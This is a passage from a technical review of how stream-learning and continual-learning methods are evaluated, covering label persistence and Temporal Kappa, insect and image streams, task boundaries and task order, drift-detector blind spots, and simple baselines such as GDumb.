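Suppose a stream has two equally common classes, and a classifier has an accuracy of 0.80 while No-Change has 0.85. The random guesser is right half the time, so the classifier's κ is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60, which looks respectable. Its Temporal Kappa is −0.05/0.15 = −0.33, because it makes 20 errors in every 100 predictions, a third more than No-Change's 15. No-Change has a κ of 0.70 on this stream.

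Temporal Kappa has no lower limit, and it becomes very sensitive to small differences in accuracy when No-Change is nearly perfect. On KDD99, where No-Change is right about 99.9% of the time, a classifier with 99.5% accuracy would have a κ_t of −4. Temporal Kappa can also be high for a useless classifier when one class is rare and labels hardly persist. On Ozone, Majority-Class never predicts a high-ozone day, yet its κ_t is (0.97 − 0.94)/0.06 = 0.5, while its κ is 0. Bifet and colleagues recommend reporting both statistics because each can reveal a failure that the other misses.

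Žliobaitė and colleagues later combined the two statistics into their geometric mean, which they set to 0 if either is negative. In the worked example above, the combined score is 0. The 2013 paper used the symbol κ₊ for temporal Kappa and the 2014 paper used it for the combination, so readers need to check which one is meant.

Souza and colleagues think temporal Kappa works around a defect in the datasets without fixing it, so they collected better data. They also argue that No-Change is the wrong baseline for methods that adapt without seeing true labels, because it uses those labels.

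### Insect streams

After reviewing more than 150 papers, Souza and colleagues found that stream-learning research relied on about 15 real-world datasets. For most of these, nobody knew whether or when the data drifted. To get streams with known drift, they used an optical sensor they were developing for insect traps. An insect flying through the sensor's infrared beam causes a flicker that reveals its wingbeat frequency. This frequency changes with temperature, so the same species produces a different signal on a warm day.

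They kept each species in its own container, which made the labels certain, and recorded about a million crossings over three months at temperatures between 20°C and 40°C. Ten of their eleven streams use both sexes of three mosquito species, which gives six classes described by 33 measurements. They ordered the recordings so that temperature followed a chosen pattern, such as steady warming or sudden jumps, and then removed the temperature from the data. They drew the recordings at random within each temperature, so only temperature and planned changes in class proportions caused drift. Each pattern has a version with balanced classes and one with imbalanced classes. The eleventh stream contains recordings of 24 classes in random order, so it should have no drift.

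The drift is large enough to affect accuracy. In a test with two species at six temperatures, one random forest trained on all temperatures was right 84% of the time, while separate forests for each temperature averaged 90%. At 24°C the gap was 20 percentage points.

Five of the eleven streams give a fair picture of the results (prequential accuracy in per cent, from Souza and colleagues):

| Stream | No-Change | Majority-Class | Naive Bayes | Hoeffding tree | Leveraging Bagging | Adaptive Random Forest |
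|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady warming, balanced | 16.04 | 11.51 | 47.37 | 45.65 | 61.42 | 64.29 |
| Sudden jumps, balanced | 28.98 | 16.07 | 50.77 | 49.85 | 68.39 | 74.34 |
| Sudden jumps, imbalanced | 29.15 | 28.49 | 52.18 | 48.46 | 72.28 | 80.02 |
| Three warming cycles, balanced | 42.39 | 16.65 | 58.55 | 58.39 | 70.91 | 74.95 |
| Random order, 24 classes | 13.06 | 18.80 | 45.99 | 44.70 | 53.58 | 70.45 |

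Naive Bayes and the Hoeffding tree, an incremental decision tree, keep learning but cannot discard old data, while the two ensembles can. On all eleven streams, both baselines came last, the two incremental learners were in the middle, and Adaptive Random Forest came first. No-Change came closest to a learner on a stream where the temperature rose, fell and rose again, with 40.46% against 47.83% for the Hoeffding tree.

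The streams from Souza and colleagues contain some temporal dependence, though less than Electricity. Souza and colleagues infer from the weak baselines that there is little, but No-Change scored more than 40% on two of the balanced streams. It should score about 17% with six balanced classes in independent order. Temporal Kappa is therefore still worth computing, and it is 0.57 for Adaptive Random Forest on the three warming cycles.

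Adaptive Random Forest led Leveraging Bagging by 17 points on the stream without drift (last row of the table), but by only 3 to 8 points on the ten streams with drift. At least part of its lead therefore probably comes from being a stronger classifier, regardless of how well it adapts.

### The same flaw in image streams

Researchers in online continual learning also score a model on the next images before it trains on them, and call the result online accuracy. Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, examined two large streams of photographs in time order. CGLM has 460,000 Wikimedia Commons photographs of 10,788 landmarks. CLOC has 39 million Flickr photographs, and the model must predict which of 713 places each one shows.

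Their blind classifier never sees an image. It predicts the most common label among the last k labels, with k chosen on separate data. On CGLM the best k was 1, which is the same as No-Change. It scored 50%, while random guessing would score 0.01%. On CLOC the best k was 10 and it scored 17%. The blind classifier probably scores well because people upload several photographs of the same place one after another.

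Hammoud and colleagues then built OverAdapt, a method to exploit this. It takes a network pretrained on a billion Instagram images, freezes everything except the last layer, and trains that layer only on the most recent examples. Its online accuracy was 82% on CGLM, more than 30 points above the best earlier method, and 27% on CLOC. But on held-out images from the whole stream, the final model scored 5% on CGLM and 1% on CLOC.

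OverAdapt had stronger pretraining than its rivals, which could explain some of its lead. To control for this, Hammoud and colleagues took a network with ordinary pretraining and trained all of it on the most recent examples. It still reached 78% and 24% online. The same set-up trained on random draws from all past images reached only 34% and 14% online, but 42% and 18% on held-out images. Most of the gain in online accuracy therefore came from concentrating on the latest examples.

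Their proposed replacement, near-future accuracy, leaves a gap between training and testing. After training on example t, the model predicts example t + 1 + S, where S is the smallest shift at which the blind classifier does no better than chance. S was 256 images on CGLM and 16,384 on CLOC. A larger shift would also remove the correlations, but it would test the model on data that had drifted further from its training data.

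The shift reversed the ranking. On CGLM, the variants trained on recent examples lost about 70 points, while those trained on random past examples scored about the same as before. When the researchers allowed several updates per step, CosineFC, a method from offline continual learning, was the best on both streams, with a near-future accuracy of 38% on CGLM and 16% on CLOC. It also scored 77% on CGLM's held-out images. Hammoud and colleagues conclude that retaining old knowledge helps a model adapt, contrary to the online accuracy results.

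### Do recent papers still use Electricity?

Some papers still report plain accuracy or error on Electricity. In *Sequential Regression Learning with Randomized Algorithms* (2025), the proposed model's error rate on this dataset settles at around 0.146, without the jumps that earlier work had found. The researchers suggest that the model's ability to adapt may explain the smooth curve. However, No-Change, which simply repeats the previous label, has an error rate of 0.147. This doesn't show that the model merely repeats labels, but the error rate alone can't rule it out.

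*Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) uses raw accuracy to compare ways of setting a drift detector's threshold, and all its scores on Electricity are below 73%. Comparing these scores with No-Change's 85.3% would be fair only if the classifiers also received each label before the next prediction. The survey by Cabrera Martin and colleagues recommends Electricity for realistic evaluation, but its section on the limits of current metrics does not mention label persistence.

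*Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams* (Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues, 2026) handles this much better. It includes Electricity among nine streams, uses only datasets whose rows are in order of arrival, and reports temporal Kappa and both baselines. On Electricity, some of the stream learners did worse than No-Change. Two tabular foundation models, large networks that predict a row's label from labelled rows supplied alongside it, had a temporal Kappa about twice that of the best ensemble. Electricity is unusual among the nine streams, since No-Change averaged only 41% across them.

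Other researchers want more temporal dependence in their data. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2026) and *MAcPNN* (2026) aim to build models that learn it, and both use new streams because the researchers found the usual benchmarks unsuitable. One method in the first paper replaces each label with the most common of that label and the four before it. If the original labels were independent and balanced, two neighbouring labels in the new stream would agree with probability 13/16, so No-Change would score 81%. A score of 80% on such a stream would not show that a model learned anything from the inputs, so these streams need the No-Change baseline at least as much as Electricity does.

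### Persistence as real information

A deployed system may have good reason to use the last label. An electricity trader knows the last half-hour's price and has no good reason to ignore it. Žliobaitė and colleagues also conclude that the best prediction uses all available information, including past labels, and they criticize ordinary stream classifiers for leaving past labels out.

They propose two ways to include it. One gives the recent labels to the classifier as extra inputs. The other multiplies the classifier's probability for each class i by P(i | last label)/P(i) and picks the class with the largest result. Suppose the classifier gives UP a probability of 0.6 on Electricity, but the last label was DOWN. UP then gets 0.6 × 0.13/0.42 = 0.19 and DOWN gets 0.4 × 0.87/0.58 = 0.60, so the prediction changes to DOWN.

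Both changes strongly improved all five classifiers that Žliobaitė and colleagues tested on Electricity and Forest Covertype. But on the persistent streams, the improved classifiers only matched No-Change or slightly beat it. The inputs apparently added little to the information in the last label, and the researchers conclude that a sophisticated classifier may not be worth the effort on such streams.

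Whether persistence is useful depends on when the labels arrive. No-Change needs the previous label immediately, which is realistic for prices but not for card fraud, where a bank may wait weeks for it. If each Electricity label depended only on the one before it, No-Change would fall from 85% to about 63% with labels two hours late. Near-future accuracy is a similar test, because predicting S examples ahead is like receiving labels S examples late. This test would be too strict for a photo site that learns each label immediately. Hammoud and colleagues call the correlations spurious, which is right for judging how well a network recognises landmarks, but the site could still use them to suggest tags.

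The natural solution is to score every method with the label delay the application will have, and to give No-Change the same delay. Verma and colleagues did the first part, delaying the labels by varying numbers of examples. All the learners lost accuracy, but the best foundation model still had the highest average at every delay, so its lead does not depend on having the latest label.

A claim about drift detection also needs a control detector that raises alarms at random, about as often as the real one. If the random detector helps just as much, the gain comes from forgetting quickly, not from detecting drift.

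## How much does the construction of the stream decide the result?

Reordering the rows of Poker-hand changed a baseline's score. Researchers who build benchmarks make similar choices deliberately when they decide where one task ends and the next begins, which task comes first, and how much the data drift. Each choice affects the scores of all methods and sometimes changes which method wins.

### Where tasks begin and end

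Split MNIST has obvious task boundaries because each pair of digits is a separate set of images. For measurements that arrive around the clock, experimenters have to choose the boundaries, and they often cut the data into periods of equal length. *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning* (Filat, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the length matters, using 40 weeks of network traffic from a Czech internet provider. A small neural network uses the previous two days of data to predict one traffic measurement ten minutes ahead.

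They cut this one stream into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days, which gives about 31, 9 or 6 tasks. Each length is a whole number of weeks plus two days, so weekdays shift in the same way from one task to the next. The network and the training budget stayed the same throughout. The table shows the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better:

| Method | 9-day tasks | 30-day tasks | 44-day tasks |
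|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 12.58 | 10.58 | 30.38 |
| ER | 13.04 | 10.88 | 30.88 |
| EWC | 13.43 | 10.77 | 26.95 |
| LwF | 12.57 | 10.52 | 27.04 |

With 9-day tasks, EWC had the highest error of the four methods, worse than using no protection against forgetting. With 44-day tasks, it had the lowest error, 11% below that of sequential fine-tuning. A researcher's choice of task length would therefore determine whether they reported that EWC helps.

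Part of the ranking held. LwF had the lowest error on two of the cuts and was only 0.09 behind EWC on the third. Filat and colleagues don't report how much the errors vary between runs, so EWC's lead there could be chance. The reversal between EWC and fine-tuning is harder to attribute to chance, because the gap went from 0.85 in favour of fine-tuning to 3.43 in favour of EWC.

Backward transfer, adapted so that a fall in error counts as improvement, changed sign with task length. For ER, it was +1.67 with 9-day tasks, the best of the four methods, and −1.95 with 44-day tasks.

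Where the stream is cut into tasks matters partly because the methods use the boundaries. At each boundary, EWC estimates which weights are important and LwF stores a copy of the network. Even sequential fine-tuning makes several passes over each task, so the cut decides which examples the network sees repeatedly before it moves on. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, predict that a learner with no access to the boundaries should have the same accuracy on each example wherever the boundaries fall. Its forgetting and backward transfer scores would still change, because researchers calculate them task by task.

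Comparing results across the table's three columns is risky because the columns are on different scales and each cut has its own test data. The scales differ because Filat and colleagues divide the target values in each task by the largest value in that task's training data, and that maximum depends on the task's length. These problems don't affect comparisons between methods within a column, which are the ones that matter here. However, the evidence comes from a single domain, and the researchers tried only cuts of fixed length.

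### A score for fragile boundaries

Filat and colleagues also propose a way to spot fragile boundaries before training any model. Their score, boundary-profile sensitivity, uses only the data. They begin by measuring how different each task's data are from the next task's, and they collect these distances into one profile. A second profile holds the distances between tasks further apart in the stream, which shows whether old patterns return. They then move each boundary at random by up to a day, recompute both profiles, and measure the change as

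D = √(½ D_near² + ½ D_far²)

where D_near and D_far are the changes in the two profiles. The score is the average of D over many random shifts.

Suppose traffic jumps to a new level at noon one day. A task boundary at that moment separates the old traffic from the new, while a boundary one day later leaves a day of new traffic in the old task. A cut with boundaries at such jumps gets a high score.

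The score was 0.12 for the 9-day tasks, 0.08 for the 30-day tasks and 0.06 for the 44-day tasks. The order was the same when Filat and colleagues moved all the boundaries by two days. They conclude that short tasks make a benchmark more fragile.

It is unclear how to use this score, though. It is lowest for the 44-day tasks, which had by far the highest errors and the widest gaps between methods. A cut can be insensitive to small shifts and still give very different results from other reasonable cuts. Part of the trend may also arise because a one-day shift is 11% of a 9-day task but only 2% of a 44-day task. The researchers didn't retrain their models on the shifted boundaries, so their experiments don't show whether a high score goes with unstable rankings.

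### Task order

There are about 10⁹² ways to divide 100 classes into ten ordered tasks of ten. *The Lie of the Average* (2025) notes that researchers usually average over a few random task sequences, and argues that this badly understates how much scores vary.

Bell and Lawrence (2022), in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, fine-tuned small networks sequentially on tasks that involved classifying striped patterns, and compared the effect of task order with ordinary variation between runs. In sets of three tasks, swapping the last two changed average forgetting by 0.11 and average accuracy by 0.06. In sequences of six tasks, a new order changed forgetting significantly more than retraining with a new random seed, which changed it by only about 0.005.

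They then looked for good orders and found that the order with the largest total distance between neighbouring tasks caused less forgetting than the order with the smallest. They had expected the least forgetting when each task resembled the one before. The result held whether they measured distance from the known properties of the patterns or by the curvature of the old task's error in the direction the new task first pushes the weights.

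The finding has limited practical value. With the second kind of distance, the longest path beat a random order significantly in only one of four experiments. The gap in forgetting between the longest and shortest paths was 0.105 for five tasks from CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object) and 0.035 for ten tasks from CIFAR-100, although the researchers had expected order to matter more in longer sequences.

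Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, derived similar results from a simplified linear model. They found that neighbouring tasks should be dissimilar and that tasks should run from the least to the most typical. Both rules also held for neural networks on image classification. They assume that the model learns each task only once and trains on it until it stops improving.

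Order affects forgetting, but it affects a comparison between methods only if a bad order lowers some methods' scores more than others'. If a hard order lowers every method's score by ten points, the ranking stays the same.

### Does a different order change the winner?

*What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests every possible order of four tasks. In each task, the model predicts where a road user will be a short time later on one kind of road layout (urban merges, highway merges, intersections or roundabouts). The paper compares sequential fine-tuning with three methods that store past examples: dark experience replay, synergetic memory rehearsal (SyReM) and gradient scenario memory (GSM). Running each of the four methods three times on all 24 orders took 288 training runs.

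Task order accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation in backward transfer and in the error on each task just after training on it, while the choice of method accounted for 1% to 3%. Almost all of the order effect came from which task was first. The urban merge task had only 5,378 records, 10 to 25 times fewer than the others. When it came first, the untrained network learned almost nothing from it, and the network's predictions were off by 21.5 metres on average. The other tasks had an average error of 1.0 to 2.8 metres when they came first. By the end of the stream, the error on urban merges was about one metre wherever the task had come in the order.

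A bad start like this produces good backward transfer because it leaves room for improvement. Li and colleagues average backward transfer over the stages of the stream, which gives the first of four tasks 11/18 of the weight in the reference error. In the six orders that began with urban merges, prediction error on earlier tasks fell by an average of 12 metres. GSM had the best average backward transfer over all orders, narrowly ahead of sequential fine-tuning, and its lead came entirely from those six orders.

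The study also found that two task orders differing only in their last two tasks gave exactly opposite rankings of the four methods by error right after learning, but this reversal means little. Results varied so much across the three repeats that the gap between the leader and the runner-up was well within ordinary variation in both orders. The differences had mostly arisen on the first task, which both orders share. With one run per order, a researcher would probably have mistaken this noise for an effect of task order.

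SyReM had the lowest average final error over the 24 task orders, at 1.08 metres, followed by GSM at 1.43. SyReM was clearly ahead in 17 of the orders, and no other method was clearly ahead in any. So task order can change the scores far more than the choice of method does without changing which method is best. This result comes from one network and four tasks, one of which was unusually small.

In *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (2026), the spread in final performance across task orders ranged from 2% to 22%, depending on the method and the domain. *MedCL-Bench* (2026), which covers biomedical text tasks, accounts for order effects by comparing methods order by order. Two of the methods it tests, Adapter and TCL, reliably beat plain replay across eight orders. Pairing the scores removes the variation that all methods share, so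 it takes fewer orders to detect a real difference.

*The Lie of the Average* proposes searching for the easiest and hardest sequences, guided by task similarity. Knowing these extremes is useful to someone who needs a guarantee against bad orders, but less relevant to someone who wants to know how a method does on a typical order. A larger random sample would be enough for that.

### Stream, cut and learner

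Korte and colleagues express the dependence on all these choices in one formula:

outcome = f(stream, cut, access; agentₜ)

agentₜ = g(agent₀, stream before t, access before t)

The stream is the data in the order they arrive, and the cut is the stream's division into tasks. Access is what the learner can see, such as stored examples or the identity of the current task. The agent is the learner at time t, which depends on its initial state and all the data it has processed since. The stream therefore affects a result through both the current data and the earlier data that shaped the learner. If two studies use the same tasks in different orders, they are testing different learners by the second task.

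The formula doesn't give the size of any of these effects, and Korte and colleagues note that the field has no way to predict forgetting from a stream, a cut and a learner. The learner includes training choices as well as the method. In *Same Methods, Different Rankings* (2026), for example, the ranking of methods also depends on which layers the experimenter trains.

To separate the effects, Korte and colleagues trained a student network to imitate a teacher network. The teacher's weights move along a smooth path, so the function the student must learn keeps changing. They took 5, 10 or 50 points on the path as tasks and divided 10,000 training examples equally among them. They fine-tuned the student on the tasks in sequence, then tested it on every task at the end.

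With more and smaller tasks, the student did worse on parts of the path unlike the end and better on parts that resembled it, even those it had seen much earlier. Presenting the 50 tasks in reverse reversed the pattern of errors along the path. Shuffling them removed any link between a task's position and how well the student retained it. A longer path with greater differences between its parts raised the final error.

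The test of task size differs somewhat from cutting one stream in different ways. With five tasks, the student is trained on only five of the teacher's functions and none of those in between, whereas each cut of the network traffic covered the whole period. The experiments also use only one learner, so they show that these choices change forgetting but can't show whether the choices change which method performs best.

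Korte and colleagues checked what 14 benchmarks specify about their construction. All specify whether the learner knows the task and whether it gets a signal at task boundaries. Only one, the robotics benchmark LIBERO, properly states what range of experience a task covers. A few give some information about how similar their tasks are, but none measures this similarity directly from the data.

Researchers have run Split CIFAR-100 with anything from 2 to 50 classes per task, and they usually draw the grouping of classes and the order of tasks anew for each run, so two papers that report results on it may have used quite different streams. Random grouping also doesn't control how similar the classes within a task are, so a method could do well because its tasks happened to be easy to tell apart. CLEAR keeps its photographs in their real order, but its makers still imposed boundaries on a gradual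 change.

Benchmarks also tend to vary several properties together. None of the 14 varies how abruptly the data change while holding fixed how the learner sees them, such as in one pass or in blocks it can revisit. The researchers chose these 14 as illustrations, so their review doesn't show how common the gaps are across the field.

### How drift detectors work

Stream-learning researchers often generate their data, and the generator decides how large the drift is. This matters especially for drift detectors.

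Cumulative detectors keep a running total of excess errors. After each prediction, the total becomes

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − p₀ − δ)

where eₜ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, p₀ is the normal error rate and δ is a small allowance. The detector raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold λ. Page-Hinkley, a common detector of this kind, replaces p₀ with the average error so far.

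Suppose the normal error rate is 10% and jumps to 40% after a drift, with δ = 0.01. Each example then adds 0.29 on average, so the total takes about 86 examples to reach a threshold of 25. But if the classifier recovers after 50 examples, the total reaches only about 14 before falling back towards zero, and the detector misses the drift. A lower threshold would catch it but also produce more false alarms.

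ADWIN keeps a window of recent errors, splits it into an older and a newer part, and compares their error rates. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, it raises an alarm. The window grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change, as Aguiar and Cano (2023) explain in *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams*.

### The blind spot

A classifier that adapts quickly can hide a drift from a detector that needs time to collect evidence. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) showed this with Adaptive Random Forest in *The Blind Spot Paradox*. Each of the forest's ten trees has its own internal ADWIN, which triggers the tree's replacement. The researchers ran a separate cumulative detector on the forest's errors, as an operator might to get a warning.

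In one simulated stream, the correct label depends on whether the sum of two inputs is above a cutoff. The cutoff changes at a known moment, and the size of the change varies so that the error rate initially rises by between 2 and 50 percentage points. With a threshold of 50, the drift detector caught fewer than 1% of drifts at any size. With a threshold of 25, it missed every drift below 11 points, 8% of those near 33 points, and 96% of those at 50 points. With a threshold of 8, it reliably caught drifts above 15 points, but a threshold that low causes too many false alarms on noisy data.

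Beyond a certain size, larger drifts are harder to detect because the forest recovers from them faster. The detector's total peaked at about 5 when the error rose by 3 points, about 33 when it rose by 19 to 25 points, and about 19 when it rose by 50. A threshold of 50 would therefore miss all of these drifts, and a threshold of 25 would detect only those of 19 to 25 points.

Minato and colleagues also replayed the streams with parts of the forest switched off. Ordinary learning in the existing trees removed 98.6% of the excess error after a drift. The first tree replacement removed only 0.7%, but it made drifts harder to detect. For a rise of 33 points and a threshold of 50, the detector caught 49 of 100 drifts when the forest could replace no trees, 18 when it could replace one, and none when it worked normally.

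Researchers could easily have missed this effect because of the generators they use. SEA, a popular generator since 2001, draws numbers between 0 and 10 and labels each example by whether the sum of two of them exceeds a threshold. Drift moves the threshold from 8 to 9, then to 7 and then to 9.5. A move from a to b changes |b² − a²|/200 of the labels, so the three drifts raise the error by 8.5, 16 and 21 points.

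In a test with Page-Hinkley and a threshold of 25, the adaptive forest missed no drifts between 9 and 25 points and did better than a single Hoeffding tree. It began to miss drifts above 25 points, and at 50 points it missed them all. No drift in SEA is larger than 25 points, so a comparison on SEA would favour the forest. A generator with larger drifts would favour a classifier that adapts more slowly. A forest that never replaced its trees missed none of the large drifts, but after the largest one it was 24 points less accurate than the adaptive forest.

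The detector and its settings also matter. On simulated financial data, Page-Hinkley found 932 of 1,080 drifts when it monitored a single tree but none when it monitored the forest, where ADWIN found 1,063. On the earlier simulated stream, however, ADWIN missed more than half of the drifts above 35 points with the default settings of River, a widely used software package. This happened because the detectors inside the forest check for drift after every example by default, while the outside detector checks only after every 32. When both checked after every example, the outside detector missed fewer than 5% of the drifts above 30 points.

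On one of the insect streams from Souza and colleagues, which contains one real drift, the Page-Hinkley detector raised 7 alarms when it monitored a single tree and 86 when it monitored the forest. Error rates on these streams are high even without drift, so the forest replaces trees unnecessarily. Each new tree has had little training and makes a burst of errors, which Page-Hinkley flags as drift.

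The 25-point border applies to one threshold and to abrupt drifts. Minato and colleagues leave gradual drift for later work.

### Ranking the detectors

The choice of classifier can also change how the detectors rank. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran three detectors on one simulated stream with gradual drift. One was DDM, which raises an alarm when the classifier's error rate rises too far above its earlier level. The score in the table is the average time between false alarms divided by the average time to detect a drift, multiplied by the share of drifts detected. A higher score is better.

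| Detector | Monitoring naive Bayes | Monitoring a Hoeffding tree | Monitoring an adaptive Hoeffding tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 10.4 | 8.8 | 7.2 |
| CUSUM (cumulative) | 14.2 | 40.4 | 22.9 |
| DDM | 29.6 | 1.1 | 14.4 |

DDM is the best of the three detectors with naive Bayes and by far the worst with a Hoeffding tree, on the same data. A paper that used only one classifier would have reported one of these rankings as a property of the detectors.

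Iovine and colleagues therefore use the same simple classifier for every detector. It divides the input space into a grid and predicts the most common class among recent examples in the same cell. They count the first alarm within a fixed window after a drift as a detection, ignore later alarms in that window, and count alarms outside any window as false. Their overall score is the product of the share of drifts found, the share of alarms that are not false, and a measure of detection speed.

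They tested ten detectors on 16 streams with nine settings of the classifier. No detector was the best on every criterion:

| Criterion | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drifts found | ADWIN | |
| Few false alarms | Page-Hinkley, DDM | ADWIN, SEED, RDDM |
| Speed of detection | ADWIN, CUSUM, HDDM, SEED | Page-Hinkley, DDM |
| Stability across classifier settings | SEED | DDM |

RDDM and HDDM are variants of DDM, and SEED compares recent statistics with older ones. ADWIN finds the most drifts but also raises many false alarms, while Page-Hinkley is slower and more conservative. Which is better depends on how harmful a missed drift is compared with a false alarm. The overall score weights the criteria equally, which may not suit a bank or a factory.

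The shared classifier makes the comparison fairer, but it limits how far the ranking applies to other systems. Page-Hinkley raises few alarms, which helps with this classifier but made it miss the drifts when Minato and colleagues paired it with an adaptive forest. The classifier also discards old examples, so its errors after an abrupt drift last only as long as its memory. Iovine and colleagues set the detection window to the same length, and a different length might favour slower detectors. They also kept every detector at its default settings, which probably put some at a disadvantage.

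The result also depends on the kind of drift. Detectors generally did worse on gradual drift than on sudden drift. Of the ten earlier detector comparisons that Aguiar and Cano list, all included sudden drift and nine included gradual drift, but only two included incremental drift. Their own benchmark has 2,760 generated streams, which differ in how many classes the drift affects and whether it changes all or only part of a class's data. A drift that changes part of one class might barely affect the overall error rate, so a detector that does well on the usual streams could miss it.

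### Are constructed streams good instruments?

One defence of constructed streams is that they are meant for controlled experiments, not to imitate real life. Korte and colleagues accept much of this. Benchmarks made by splitting an image collection are easy to build and reproduce, and much of the reliable knowledge about forgetting comes from them. *Towards Principled Continual Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses this control to present the same tasks in several orders. A smooth order tests gradual adaptation, an abrupt one tests stability under large changes, and an order from easy to hard tests whether a method benefits from starting with easy tasks.

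The blind spot is a good argument for this defence. Minato and colleagues could find it because they knew when the drift happened and could vary its size while keeping everything else the same. This is much harder on real data. In one of the insect streams, five sudden temperature changes shifted the error rate by +68, −15, +24, −27 and −13 points. Three of these changes made classification easier, so a detector that looks for rising errors had little chance of noticing them.

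An experimenter can learn how drift size affects a detector only by varying the size. SEA's drifts come in three sizes, all too small to show the blind spot, so researchers who use its usual settings learn only how methods compare at those sizes. A benchmark with one task order or one task length has the same limitation. Using real data doesn't remove the problem. On real network traffic, EWC went from last to first when Filat and colleagues changed the length of the tasks.

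Some applications determine which task length to use. If a provider retrains its traffic model every month, 30-day tasks match its practice, and results for 9-day tasks matter little. For a general benchmark, Li and colleagues recommend stating which orders a score averages over, putting each task first equally often, and reporting final error alongside scores that depend heavily on the first task. With dated data, researchers can vary the task boundaries in the same way, but they shouldn't shuffle the periods to get more orders, because that would remove the trends and seasons that a deployed model has to follow.

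## Do simple baselines beat specialised methods, and at what cost?

A reported gain also depends on which methods the researchers chose for comparison. On Electricity, most published classifiers scored below No-Change, a rule that ignores the inputs. In continual learning, researchers between 2018 and 2024 ran several deliberately simple methods on benchmarks that others had used to test complicated ones, and the simple methods often won. They won for different reasons, and some of them take a lot of computing resources to run.

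### Better optimisers and plain replay

Hsu and colleagues showed on Split MNIST that sequential fine-tuning with plain gradient descent could outperform elastic weight consolidation (EWC). They also tried other simple methods, including Adagrad, an optimiser that takes smaller steps on weights that have already had large updates, and a uniform penalty on all weight changes, which is EWC with every weight counted as equally important. In the task-incremental scenario, Adagrad scored 98.06% and the uniform penalty 98.18%, against 97.70% for EWC. They suggest that Adagrad helps because it makes only small changes to weights that earlier tasks used often. Unlike EWC, Adagrad doesn't require known task boundaries.

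None of these regularisation methods got above 23% in the class-incremental scenario, but plain replay did. They also use memory, because they store old values and importance estimates for the weights. Hsu and colleagues gave replay the same space as an online version of EWC, about 1.14 million numbers, which is enough for 1,100 images. Replay scored 90.78% and online EWC 19.77%. MNIST pixels have only 256 grey levels, so each can be stored in one byte instead of four without losing anything. The same space then holds 4,400 images, and replay scored 95.59%. The best specialised method, which generates imitations of old images, scored 92.56%, and training on all tasks at once scored 97.53%.

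Earlier papers had mostly compared their methods with fine-tuning under Adam, without tuning that baseline as carefully as the new method. But the simple methods weren't always best. On a version of MNIST where each task scrambles the pixels differently, online EWC and a similar method were significantly better than Adagrad in one of the three scenarios.

### GDumb: training only on the memory

*GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020), short for "greedy sampler and dumb learner", went further and did no learning during the stream. The sampler fills a memory of k examples and keeps the classes balanced. It stores a new example if the class is new or has less than its equal share of the memory. If the memory is full, it first deletes a random example of the largest class. With k = 500 on Split MNIST, the memory holds about 250 images of each digit after the first task and 50 of each after the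 last. When someone needs predictions, the learner trains a network from scratch on only the memory.

Prabhu, Torr and Dokania tested GDumb in ten settings from other papers, without tuning. The table shows its accuracy (%) in six of them, alongside that of the best competing method in the same comparison. For the two class-incremental CIFAR-100 streams, the table reports average incremental accuracy.

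| Setting | Stored images | GDumb | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, one pass | 500 | 91.9 | 87.6 (MIR) |
| Split CIFAR-10, one pass | 500 | 45.8 | 40.0 (MIR) |
| Split CIFAR-10, one pass | 1,000 | 61.3 | 49.3 (MIR) |
| CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks, many passes | 2,000 | 45.2 | 63.8 (BiC) |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes and then one at a time, many passes | 1,000 to 2,000 | 58.4 | 61.4 (PODNet) |
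| CIFAR-100, task-incremental, one pass | 1,105 | 60.3 | 68.5 (plain replay) |

In the settings where GDumb won by a wide margin, a method could use each image from the stream only once but could train on its stored images any number of times. GDumb made many passes over its few hundred stored images. MIR, which replays the stored examples that the next update would harm most, had barely trained its network by the end of the stream. With 500 stored images, GDumb trained on only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set and still won, so the other methods apparently learned very little from the remaining images.

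When methods were allowed many passes over each task, GDumb's competitors could learn from images before discarding them. BiC, which corrects a network's bias towards recent classes, then finished the 20-task stream at 46.9%, and GDumb finished at 24.1%. On the stream that starts with 50 classes, BiC's average dropped to 47.1%. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania suggest that such corrections work best with a few large tasks and deteriorate over many small ones. GDumb's score rose by 13 points on the 50-class stream, even though it again ended with only 20 images per class, probably because that setting begins with a network already trained on the 50 classes.

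GDumb also seemed fast to train. It took 60 seconds on an older graphics card, while A-GEM took 449 seconds and GEM 5,238 on a faster one. But GDumb's time covers only a single training run at the end of the stream. If people needed predictions after each of 20 tasks, GDumb would have to train 20 times, which would take about 20 minutes. If they needed a prediction for every incoming example, it would be too slow to use.

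### Class means on frozen features

A pretrained network makes an even simpler method possible. Janson, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning*, froze a pretrained transformer and used it to turn each image x into a vector of features φ(x). For each class c, their baseline stores only the mean of those vectors over the n_c training images of that class:

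μ_c = (1/n_c) Σ φ(x)

A nearest-mean classifier assigns a new image to the class whose mean is closest. Each training example changes only the mean of its own class, so learning a new class can't change what the model stored about the old ones. The order of the tasks doesn't affect the final result either.

Janson and colleagues report that the baseline scored 88.53% on Split CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, better than most of the specialised methods that started from the same network. They also found it competitive or better on a second benchmark, CORe50.

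On Split CIFAR-100, the pretrained features already separate most of the classes, so a continual-learning method can add little. A paper that reports only a prompt method's high score on this benchmark omits the most informative comparison, the frozen network without prompts.

### Resetting the model

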